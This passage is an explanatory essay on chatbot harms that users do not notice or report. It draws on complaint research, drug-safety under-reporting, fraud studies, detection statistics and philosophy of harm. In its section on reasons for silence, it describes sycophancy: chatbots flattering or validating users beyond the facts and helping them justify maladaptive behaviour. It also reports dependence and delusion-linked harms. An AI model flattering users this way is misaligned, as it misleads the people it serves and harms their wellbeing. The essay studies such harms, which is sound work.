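# Harms from AI chatbots that users do not notice or report, and how to detect them

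## How a harm becomes a complaint

OpenAI's ChatGPT, the most widely used AI chatbot, had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, by the company's count. People use chatbots for code, homework, legal and medical questions, and quite often for company. Some of this use leaves them worse off. For example, a chatbot may give a confident but wrong answer about divorce law, or a lonely user may spend evenings with a chatbot that they used to spend with friends.

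Companies and authorities learn of much of this harm through signals that users choose to send, such as ratings, support messages, reviews, incident reports and lawsuits. This complaint-based detection misses two overlapping groups of cases, which are unnoticed harms, which the affected person does not perceive while they happen, and unreported harms, which reach no complaint channel whether or not anybody noticed them. Most unnoticed harms also go unreported, though a relative or a doctor sometimes speaks up for the person affected. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people were debating the harms of AI "in a data vacuum". Nobody could tell the public how many users had asked a chatbot for a diagnosis, or how often the answer was wrong.

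### The channels and what they take

The easiest way to complain about a chatbot's answer is to click the thumbs-down button under it, but most people don't. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers typed about 36,000 prompts and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. An automatic classifier found negative sentiment in about 7% of the prompts, roughly 2,500 messages. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on a reply that annoyed a developer, the ratings would have flagged fewer than one in twelve of those replies.

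Members of the public can be more willing to rate answers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that when Meta opened its experimental chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022, 31% of the users who agreed to share their data rated at least one answer. Users who pressed thumbs-down then saw a menu of reasons, listed in *BlenderBot 3* (2022): off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. Every option except "other" describes a defect in a single answer, so a user whose trouble had built up over two months of pleasant conversations could choose only "other".

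An in-app report or a support message takes more work, because the user has to decide that something went wrong, find the form and describe the problem. Somebody at the company then has to read it. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude complaining on Reddit that their feedback and support emails went unanswered. App reviews and forum posts reach more people, but they come only from users willing to tell strangers what happened to them.

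Public incident databases depend largely on news coverage and on volunteers who submit cases, so someone must already have thought the event worth reporting. Support groups run smaller collections. The Human Line Project, based in Montreal, put a form on its website for people who believed that a chatbot had damaged their mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 185 usable accounts submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. Third parties, including relatives, partners and friends, wrote 90 of them.

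To complain to a regulator, a user has to know that the agency exists and that it deals with chatbots. Few Americans complain. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in the year covered by Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Some of those complaints were about difficulty cancelling a subscription. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported a total of about 200 complaints in the agency's database against all the major AI companies.

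Courts demand the most from people with a complaint, because a private plaintiff needs an injury he can describe, a lawyer, and an argument that the product caused the injury. Public authorities can spare individuals part of that burden, but they have to hear of a kind of harm before they can pursue it. The FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies by the end of September 2026, as CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

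### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes the steps that come before a complaint. Most research in the sociology of law began with courts and their case files, but this paper examines injuries that never reach a court. It starts with the "unperceived injurious experience", such as a cancer in someone who lives downwind of a nuclear test site and does not know he is ill. A dispute can arise only if he first recognizes the experience as an injury (naming), then holds someone else at fault for it (blaming), and then seeks a remedy from whoever he thinks is responsible (claiming).

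One example is asbestosis among shipyard workers, who took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. It became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted.

Felstiner and colleagues hold that most cases drop out early, because people fail to perceive the injury, perceive it but blame nobody, or complain to friends but never to the party responsible. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious, and less likely to speak up if they do. Publicity can change this suddenly. After a woman described on a Chicago television programme how she won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic citation, hundreds of women telephoned the station to report similar experiences from before the broadcast. Complaints can therefore rise sharply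 without a rise in harm.

Applied to chatbots, the account has four steps: the product harms a person, and the person notices the harm, connects it to the product, and reports it. Connecting the harm to the product is called attribution, which is slightly weaker than blaming. A user can recognize that he sleeps less because of late-night chats without thinking OpenAI is at fault. If he blames his own lack of discipline, he has made the attribution but probably won't report the harm.

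### The chain as arithmetic

Multiplying the links together gives the number of reports that a company should expect:

expected reports = users × share harmed × P(notice) × P(attribute) × P(report)

Each P is the probability of a step among people who got through the previous one. P(attribute) is the chance that a user who has noticed the harm connects it with the chatbot. P(report) is the chance that a user who has made that connection reports the harm through a complaint channel.

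A hypothetical chatbot has a million users and two faults. The first is that heavy evening use makes 20,000 users lonelier. Because the change is gradual, only 1,000 of them notice it, 200 of those suspect the chatbot, and 4 tell the company. The second is a billing error that overcharges 1,000 users. Of these, 950 notice the charge, about 900 know where it came from, and about 90 complain.

| | Loneliness effect | Billing error |
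|---|---|---|
| Users harmed | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, notice | 1,000 | 950 |
| Of these, connect it with the chatbot | 200 | about 900 |
| Of these, report it | 4 | about 90 |

The loneliness effect reaches twenty times as many people as the invoice problem but produces less than a twentieth as many reports. A manager who ranked problems by number of complaints would fix the invoices and treat the other four messages as miscellaneous.

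A better complaint form would do little for users who don't blame the chatbot for the harm it causes them. If a chatbot made 20,000 users lonelier but only 200 of them blamed it, the company would receive 200 reports even if everyone who blamed it complained. Felstiner and colleagues similarly suspected that small claims courts and waivers of court costs mainly help people who have already named an injury and blamed somebody for it.

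Trends are also hard to detect when a harm produces few reports. If the loneliness effect doubled, expected reports would rise from 4 to 8. But when the true average is 4, a count of 8 or more occurs by chance about one time in twenty, so an analyst could easily dismiss the increase. A doubled billing error would raise complaints from 90 to 180, which an analyst would easily notice.

No one can estimate the number of harmed users from the number of reports without knowing the probabilities. Four reports could mean 20,000 harmed users if the harm is reported as rarely as the loneliness effect, or about 44 if it is reported as often as the billing error. These figures are made up. The closest measured ones come from medicine and consumer protection, where reporting systems also miss many real cases.

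The chain is a simplification. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* (Fitzgerald and Dickins, 1981) points out that naming, blaming and claiming overlap. A user might read an article about chatbot dependence, suspect the product, and only then notice how rarely he goes out. The formula also leaves out mistaken reports from people who blame a chatbot for something it did not cause. Neither complication changes the outcome for the 19,000 users in the example who never noticed the harm and so won't complain. Fitzgerald and Dickins wrote that many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded".

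### Four reasons for silence

Harmed users may say nothing because they like the effect, do not notice it, do not connect it with the AI, or cannot report it. More than one reason can apply to the same user, but it helps to distinguish them because they call for different remedies.

The oddest reason for not complaining about an effect is liking it. The clearest source of such effects is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. One Reddit user quoted by Li and colleagues noticed this, writing that ChatGPT "will only help you justify maladaptive behaviors". Presumably many people who get that kind of help are glad of it. Felstiner and colleagues define an injurious experience as one that the person who has it disvalues, so on their account a welcome effect never begins the process that leads to a complaint. Philosophers disagree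 about whether such an effect can count as a harm.

A more familiar problem is that users don't see the effect. Someone who asks about the divorce laws in his state usually has no other answer to check the chatbot's against. Expertise helps only partly. Nam and colleagues concede that a professional developer may be satisfied with a plausible reply that is subtly wrong, and they consider this a basic problem for any evaluation based on feedback.

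Users may notice that they are lonely, sleeping badly or losing skills but blame something other than the chatbot, because these problems develop over months and have many possible causes. In the Human Line accounts, companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, at 20%. Someone who was already lonely can easily attribute feeling lonelier to that existing loneliness.

Finally, some users cannot report harm. They may be children, acutely ill, or dead; four of the second-hand accounts describe a suicide. Clinicians coded loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognises that they are unwell, in 40.5% of the 185 accounts. The share was 38 percentage points higher in accounts by other people than in users' own accounts. Morrin and colleagues think people in an acute delusional episode may be less able to recognise or report what is happening. They add that other people may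 also write in mostly about severe and conspicuous cases, and the study's data cannot separate the two explanations.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem in consumer purchases. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) restates a distinction he first drew in 1970 between search qualities and experience qualities. Buyers can check search qualities, such as the style of a dress, before paying. They learn about experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only through use. Buyers' main control over experience qualities is to not buy a bad product again.

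*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third class, credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a driver can tell whether his car runs again but not whether it needed the new engine or only an adjustment, and he leaves satisfied in either case.

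Researchers have nonetheless caught sellers of credence goods overselling without relying on complaints. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Patients who believe they needed their operations have no reason to complain, so the excess showed up only in the comparison with better-informed people. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

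A chatbot is a mixture of these goods. Users find out within a minute whether its code runs, so that is an experience quality. The soundness of its legal advice is a credence quality for most people who need to ask, and so is its effect on their mood over a year. Unlike the mechanic, who knows what was wrong with the car, a chatbot company may know no more than its users about what a year of conversation does to them. That makes deliberate fraud less likely but harm harder to detect, since there may be no informed party to question.

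Markets can discipline sellers of credence goods under certain conditions. One condition in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model is that customers can verify which treatment they received, or that sellers are legally liable for treatment that is insufficient to fix the problem. It seems unlikely that either would hold for a user who has slowly grown lonelier.

### What complaints catch well

Complaints can still reveal harms. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) drew on them for *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report on the chatbots that banks use for customer service. One customer was told through a bank's chat service that the bank would open a dispute and credit him within 48 hours, but days later he found that no dispute existed. Another was stuck in what the CFPB calls a "doom loop", unable to reach a human or pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, and expected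 a late fee. Such complaints allowed the bureau to identify possible breaches of the law. Both customers had noticed the problem, knew which company was responsible, and had money at stake.

Li and colleagues studied chatbot problems that people volunteered on Reddit. They gathered posts from 51 communities between November 2022 and June 2025, and after filtering kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used a language model to sort each reported problem into one of seven categories from a risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model's categories matched the researchers' labels for 87% of the 200 entries they had labelled by hand.

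Most of the reports (58.39%) described performance failures and fell under "Valid and Reliable", the category that covers invented facts, inconsistent answers and misunderstood requests. "Accountable and Transparent" followed with 16.35% and "Secure and Resilient" with 9.27%. "Safe", which includes emotional over-reliance and dangerous advice, made up 6.39%. Li and colleagues infer that users mostly report problems that are immediately apparent in daily use.

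That reading is plausible, but the percentages cannot prove it, because wrong answers may really be nine times as common as harms to safety. The researchers collected posts by searching for the names of chatbots, so they would have missed someone who wrote about feeling isolated but did not mention the app he talked to every night. The seven products also leave out companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where emotional harm is probably more common.

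Some users do identify the slower harms. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analyses discussions in two Reddit communities, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. People who post in a forum with a name like r/ChatbotAddiction have noticed a problem and attributed it to chatbots, perhaps with help from the name, much as the broadcast helped the callers in Chicago. Their accounts are good evidence that dependence on chatbots occurs, but they cannot be used to estimate how many dependent users have never looked for such a forum.

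### Trials, cohorts and effect sizes

To find harms that users do not report, researchers have to measure outcomes themselves. Felstiner and colleagues suggested reading loan contracts to find house buyers injured by unfair loans. They also noted that asking people about symptoms may change what they perceive.

Researchers mostly use randomised trials and cohort studies to find harms that users do not notice or report. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who uses a product, or who uses it more. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if one group ends up clearly lonelier, the product is the likely cause. A cohort study follows the same people over time without assigning their use. It can run for years and cover habits that no ethics board would let researchers impose, but heavy users may have differed from light users from the start. If lonely people seek out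 chatbots, a cohort study will show a link between chatbot use and loneliness even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

Researchers often give the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely an outcome normally varies between people. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and a chatbot raises every user's score by 0.2 SD. The average user moves to the old 58th percentile, a change he would hardly feel. But if severe loneliness means scoring more than two SD above the old average, the number of severely lonely people among a million users rises from about 23,000 to about 36,000.

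## How much reporting systems in medicine and consumer protection miss

The under-reporting rate is the share of real cases that never enter a reporting system. To calculate it, researchers need a fuller count of cases to compare with the reports. Nobody has such a count for chatbot harms, but researchers in medicine and consumer protection have produced some by searching patient records, surveying the public and obtaining the customer lists of fraudulent companies. In most comparisons with these counts, reports covered only a small share of the cases.

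### Drug reactions and hospital injuries

Health authorities rely on doctors to report suspected side effects of medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many of the cases had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% of cases had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

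That range makes it hard to estimate the true number of cases from the number of reports. If 82% of cases go unreported, each report represents five or six cases, but at 98% it represents 50. Under-reporting is also high for serious reactions. In general practice, the median rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions.

Reporting systems miss even severe, visible harms. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is an often fatal drug reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme, although the doctors had surely noticed that their patients were ill. Staff at one Australian centre had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In *Factors Associated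 with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note that their earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge of reporting and attitudes towards it.

Hospitals also ask staff to report injuries caused by care. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared these voluntary reports with two other methods, using the records of 795 adults admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004. The first was the federal Patient Safety Indicators, which a computer derives from the diagnosis codes entered at discharge. The second was the Global Trigger Tool, a procedure for searching patient records for warning signs.

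With the trigger tool, two or three trained employees, usually nurses and pharmacists, review a patient's closed chart for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug, or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they read further to work out whether the patient came to harm and how badly, and a doctor has to sign off on the result. The method can find injuries that nobody recognised at the time, because a nurse who gives an antidote records it in the chart anyway.

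The three methods together found 393 injuries. The trigger tool found 354, the Patient Safety Indicators 35 and the voluntary reports 4. Eight of the injuries ended in death, and staff had reported none of those. At one hospital, a separate team also reviewed everything on file about each patient. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients that review found to be injured, and voluntary reporting identified none.

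The hospitals had well-developed safety programmes, which makes the four reports more striking, but they may not be typical. The count includes many lesser injuries (227 of the 393 were temporary harms that needed treatment). The institute that developed the trigger tool partly funded the study. Classen and colleagues still consider their total a minimum, because some injuries are not recorded in the chart.

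Hospitals have improved since then. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), traced known injuries to Medicare patients and found that hospitals had missed 49% of them, compared with 86% in HHS OIG's 2012 review. In many of the missed cases, staff saw what happened to the patient but did not consider it harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly.

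### Which fraud victims complain

People who lose money to fraud have a stronger motive to report it than doctors have to file reports, but few complain to an authority. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three national surveys sponsored by the FTC. About 45% of fraud victims complained to someone beyond family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer. Only 4.8% complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about companies.

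Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Sixty-one percent of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair, a credence good as described in the previous section. About 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud went to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. Anderson's figures don't show why, but the dieters may have been embarrassed or may have blamed their own willpower.

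Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, had firmer numbers for the victims, because he worked at the FTC and could use the customer databases of nine companies that the authorities had pursued. He matched them with complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools complaints to public agencies and Better Business Bureaus. Four of the nine cases show the spread:

| Case | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
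|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (company undisclosed) | 12,311,307 | 0.35 | about $40–90 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | 0.95 | about $90 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | 7.3 | about $110 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | 143.8 | about $2,800 |

MoneyNow's victims complained about 400 times as often as those of Case B. Differences in the amount lost explain much of this gap, but buyers of SimplePure's supplements also complained only about an eighth as often as Platinum's victims, despite losing nearly as much. Two cases can't prove that supplement buyers are less likely to complain, though the pattern fits Anderson's result for weight-loss products. Raval's sample also leaves out frauds that drew few complaints, since he included only companies with at least 150.

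Earlier research had found little difference in who complains. *Unhappy customers* (2010) matched more than 24,000 complaints with census data and found that education, age and minority status were not strongly linked to complaining, while people with lower incomes and people in rural areas complained less. Raval objects that such studies do not account for who was harmed. If one community suffers more fraud but reports a smaller share of it, its complaint rate can look ordinary.

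Raval estimated that complaints per victim were 61% lower in areas where all residents are black than in areas with no black residents. The corresponding gap for Hispanic residents was 43%. After correcting for this, he estimated that heavily black areas had more than three times the fraud of areas with few black residents, although their raw complaint rate was only slightly higher. The gap in complaints was present even when victims had lost thousands of dollars and had strong reason to find out where to complain, so he doubts that lack of information explains it and suspects lower social trust. His data describe postcodes rather than individuals, so it is somewhat uncertain which residents of an area didn't complain.

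### How drug regulators look for signals

Drug regulators know that most cases never reach them, so they look at proportions as well as totals. When reports arrive too fast for staff to read them all, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices* recommends statistics that pick out drugs with an unusually high share of reports about one kind of event. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that the expected share comes from reports about other drugs in the same database.

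A common statistic is the reporting odds ratio. In a made-up database of 100,000 reports, 1,000 concern drug A:

| Reports about | Liver failure | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 495 | 98,505 |

reporting odds ratio = (20 / 980) ÷ (495 / 98,505) ≈ 4.1

The odds that a report mentions liver failure are about four times as high for drug A as for other drugs. With only 20 reports, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is wide, from about 2.6 to 6.4. A typical rule flags the combination if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three or five reports. Experts then examine the cases, since a high ratio does not prove that the drug caused the liver failure.

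If doctors reported only half as many of each kind of problem with drug A, the top row would become 10 and 490 and the ratio would stay the same. Regulators can therefore learn a good deal from a system that misses 94% of cases, as long as it misses different kinds of cases at similar rates.

That condition fails when the outcome is common anyway. Suppose that 100,000 people take drug A, and that it causes 40 cases of liver failure. Their doctors can find no other explanation and report half of them, which gives the 20 reports in the table. The drug also doubles the number of heart attacks, from 1,000 to 2,000. Most of these patients are old, or smoke, or have high blood pressure, so their doctors see nothing odd and report one heart attack in a hundred. That gives 20 reports as well. But heart attacks already make up 2% of the reports about other drugs, many of which people take for heart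 disease:

reporting odds ratio = (20 / 980) ÷ (1,980 / 97,020) = 1.0

The statistic flags the 40 cases of liver failure but misses 1,000 additional heart attacks. If drug A did not harm the heart, there would have been 10 heart attack reports and a ratio of 0.5, but the regulator has no version of the drug without this harm to compare it with.

Loneliness, poor sleep and falling grades are similarly common. A database of chatbot complaints would have a further problem, because the expected share would come from complaints about other chatbots. If all chatbots made users lonelier to a similar degree, loneliness would make up a similar share of complaints about each, and every ratio would be close to 1.

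### Vioxx and DES

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many patients who took it had arthritis and were at an age when heart attacks are common, so an individual doctor had little reason to suspect the drug.

Randomised trials exposed the effect. In a large trial published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because nobody in it took a placebo. A later trial, testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, compared it with a placebo. Heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common on the drug, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004. Researchers led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration also studied the health records of a large cohort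 in California and found that serious heart disease was more common among people on rofecoxib than among people on a related painkiller. All three studies counted heart attacks in everyone they followed, whether or not patients or their doctors suspected the drug.

From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed vaginal cancer in their teens or early twenties. Hardly any complaint system could have connected the cancer to the drug, because it appeared so long after the prescription and the daughters might not have known their mothers had taken DES.

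Doctors in Boston linked the drug DES to clear-cell adenocarcinoma because this cancer was almost unknown in young women, so a handful of cases was enough to start an investigation. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues compared eight patients with 32 other young women born at about the same time. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other women's mothers had. If DES had caused depression in the same small number of daughters, eight more depressed young women in Boston would have attracted no attention. Researchers later found that the daughters also had more trouble with fertility and pregnancy. These problems are common, but the cancer had already given researchers a reason to follow the women closely.

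### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

Statisticians have found ways to learn more from reports than a count or a ratio shows. If a city receives few reports of problems such as fallen trees from a neighbourhood, it cannot tell from the number alone whether few problems occur there or residents rarely report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) separate these two explanations by using repeated reports of the same problem.

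The first report shows that the problem exists. The researchers then count further reports until an inspector arrives or a set period ends. If ten fallen branches receive 20 further reports over a combined 100 days, the reporting rate is 0.2 a day for each branch. When reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the average wait for the first one is 1 / 0.2, or five days. If the wind clears each branch away after ten days, the expected share that nobody reports is e^(−0.2 × 10), or about 14%.

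New York residents took an estimated 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For lower-risk problems with roots, sewers or pavements, which are often underground, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. The researchers tested their predictions on damage from a storm in August 2020, because they knew roughly when it had occurred. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' predicted and actual delays correlated closely (0.88), but the correlation for single incidents was much weaker (0.20).

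The method assumes that several people can come across the same incident and report it independently. Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat. Conversations with chatbots are usually even more private. An analyst could treat a fault in the chatbot as the incident and each user's complaint as a duplicate report, which might work for an outage or a widely repeated wrong answer. But this would only estimate how quickly complaints about the fault arrive, and the number of harmed users would remain unknown. The calculation also starts from the first report, so it cannot be used for harm that nobody notices.

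### Testing whether reports reveal harm to a group

A single report may mean little until someone compares it with others, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) turn that comparison into a statistical test by comparing each user group's share of the reports with its share of all users.

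Suppose that teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 17.5% of the reports of harm, which is 1.75 times their share. They might suffer more harm, or they might just report more readily. Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of real cases, and assume a limit on how far a group's ratio can exceed the average. If the limit is 1.25, then

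relative risk ≥ 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

so teenagers experience the harm at least 40% more often than the average user. The test can run after every new report, with a threshold that keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group as over-represented below a chosen level, such as 10%.

Dai and colleagues applied the test to past American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they arrived. One version, set to detect groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. However, the test had the advantage of starting with myocarditis already singled out as a suspected harm. Doctors' case studies had raised that suspicion in early 2021.

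They also tried the test on about 183,000 rejected mortgage applications, with simulated complaints. At the most sensitive setting, the same version needed roughly 400 to 640 reports to flag its first group, which did have a rate of unwarranted refusals at least 65% above average. But the simulations assumed that between 10% and 100% of rejected applicants complained, depending on their finances and the scenario, which is a far higher share than among Raval's fraud victims. Rejected applicants also know that they were rejected.

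The inference depends on the assumed limit, which reports alone cannot confirm. If parents notice a teenager's trouble more often than anyone notices an adult's, the teenagers' ratio may exceed the limit and the test will exaggerate their risk. The opposite error is easier to make with harms that people overlook. If a group suffers twice the average harm but produces 61% fewer reports per case than average, a gap as large as the one Raval estimated, its share of reports will be 2 × 0.39 = 0.78 times its share of users, and the test will miss it.

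The test also can detect only differences between groups. It would miss a chatbot that harmed all of its users equally, because each group would file its expected share of the reports, however many there were. If no user noticed the harm, there would be no genuine reports to compare.

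## Whether an effect that users welcome or never notice is a harm

Tom, an invented user, has talked to a companion chatbot most evenings for a year. He used to play football on Tuesdays and see two old friends at weekends, but he has stopped doing both. He is content, and glad that he sees fewer people than before. Neither he nor anyone else will complain. Researchers who measured his social life would still find a large change, and they would have to decide whether to record it as a harm.

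### Harms that nobody feels

The Epicureans of ancient Greece argued that nothing can be bad for a person unless he experiences it as unpleasant, so death is no misfortune for the person who dies. The saying that what you don't know can't hurt you is an everyday version of this idea. *Death* (Nagel, 1970) objects that this idea rules out too much. It implies that a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but are always polite to his face, suffers no misfortune if he never finds out.

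A defender could answer that betrayal is bad only because people suffer when they learn of it. Nagel prefers the view that the betrayal itself is bad for the man, which would also explain why discovering it hurts.

Another of Nagel's examples is closer to Tom. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies the few desires he has left. The injured man does not mind his condition, yet most people would call it a catastrophe for him. Nagel concludes that a person's good and ill fortune depend on his history and his possibilities as well as his current state of mind. He admits that it is hard to say how realistic a possibility has to be before losing it counts as a misfortune. For example, a user who has a chatbot write all his letters may never become a good writer, but he might not have become one without the chatbot either.

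The Epicurean argument excludes fewer chatbot effects than it seems to. A user who sleeps badly because of late-night chats feels tired the next day, whatever he blames for it. Loneliness is unpleasant even if it grows too slowly for him to notice the change. Tiredness and loneliness are both experiences, so an Epicurean can count them as harms. The dispute is about effects the user never experiences, as when a company's staff pass around his private messages and laugh at them.

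### Interests and comparisons

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg defines harm as the invasion of an interest, a definition he returned to in *Harm to Others* (1984). On his account, a person has an interest in anything he stands to gain or lose by, so a harm can go unnoticed. If someone spreads lies about Feinberg among hundreds of strangers in a remote part of the country, they harm his interest in a good reputation even if he never hears of it.

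He distinguishes welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests are in things that people need for almost any plan of life, such as health and enough money. A person has an interest in these things even if he doesn't want them. Ulterior interests are in long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. A person has these interests only because he wants those things, so they change when his wants change. A passing desire, such as wanting to go to the cinema, does not create an interest.

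If companionship is a welfare interest, as health is, Tom has suffered a harm even if he is pleased. If friendship was instead one of his long-range goals, he had a stake in it only until he gave up that goal, so it matters whether his friendships faded before or after he stopped caring about them. Feinberg does not think that a person is worse off merely because his life is less admirable. Becoming kind would make a contented scoundrel a better man, but it would not benefit him unless he wanted to be good. By the same reasoning, researchers can't conclude that Tom has suffered a harm just because they admire sociable people.

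The counterfactual comparative account, which Carlson calls probably the most widely held, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. An event harms a person if she would have been better off without it:

harm = well-being without the event − well-being with the event (if this is above zero)

On this account, a chatbot harms users if they are worse off than they would have been without it, so comparing them with their own past is not enough. Tom sees fewer people than he did a year ago, but that may be because both friends have had babies and the football team has folded. If he would have been just as isolated and content without the chatbot, it has not harmed him. Users whose mood has stayed level may still have been harmed, if their mood would have improved without the chatbot. A randomised trial estimates the average difference the chatbot makes to users.

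The philosopher Ben Bradley considers the counterfactual account of harm the most plausible one available but fatally flawed, as de Villiers-Botha (2017) explains in *Harm*. One objection concerns omissions. *Doing Harm* discusses a case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harms him by keeping them. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. The account also implies that a company that decided against a feature reminding users to ring a friend would harm everyone whom the reminder would have helped.

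Bradley's other objection concerns pre-emption, where a second cause would have done the same damage. If a man dies of poison moments before a bullet would have killed him, the account Bradley is criticizing implies that the poison did him almost no harm, because he would have died anyway. Chatbots may often fit this pattern. If Tom would have spent the same evenings with a rival app, then on this account his own app has not harmed him. The same reasoning applies to the rival's users if they would otherwise have used a similar app.

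Hanna, in *Harm*, defends the account against both objections. Bradley rejected it and proposed that philosophers do without the concept of harm altogether. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes him calling attempts to explain the concept "a mess". The pre-emption problem matters to researchers because the effect of chatbots as a whole could be large even if no single app makes much difference. A trial that takes away one app and leaves its rivals available could therefore miss an effect that a trial taking away all of them might detect.

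### Is Tom worse off?

The counterfactual account also depends on a view of what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually divide these views into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, Tom's contentment counts in the chatbot's favour, but the chatbot may still harm him. If his evenings with it average 6 on a ten-point scale of pleasantness, and evenings with his friends would have averaged 7, he loses an average of one point an evening, even though he enjoys every one. Hedonists also count later years, so a pleasant year with the chatbot may leave him worse off overall if it means that nobody visits him when he is later in hospital.

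On the simplest desire theory, a person is better off if he gets what he currently wants, so the chatbot has done Tom no harm. But this version implies that an adolescent who wants to shoot himself because his mother has banned him from a nightclub would be better off doing it. On more careful versions, a person's well-being depends on his desires over his whole life, mainly on his desires about its overall shape, or on what he would want if he knew all the facts.

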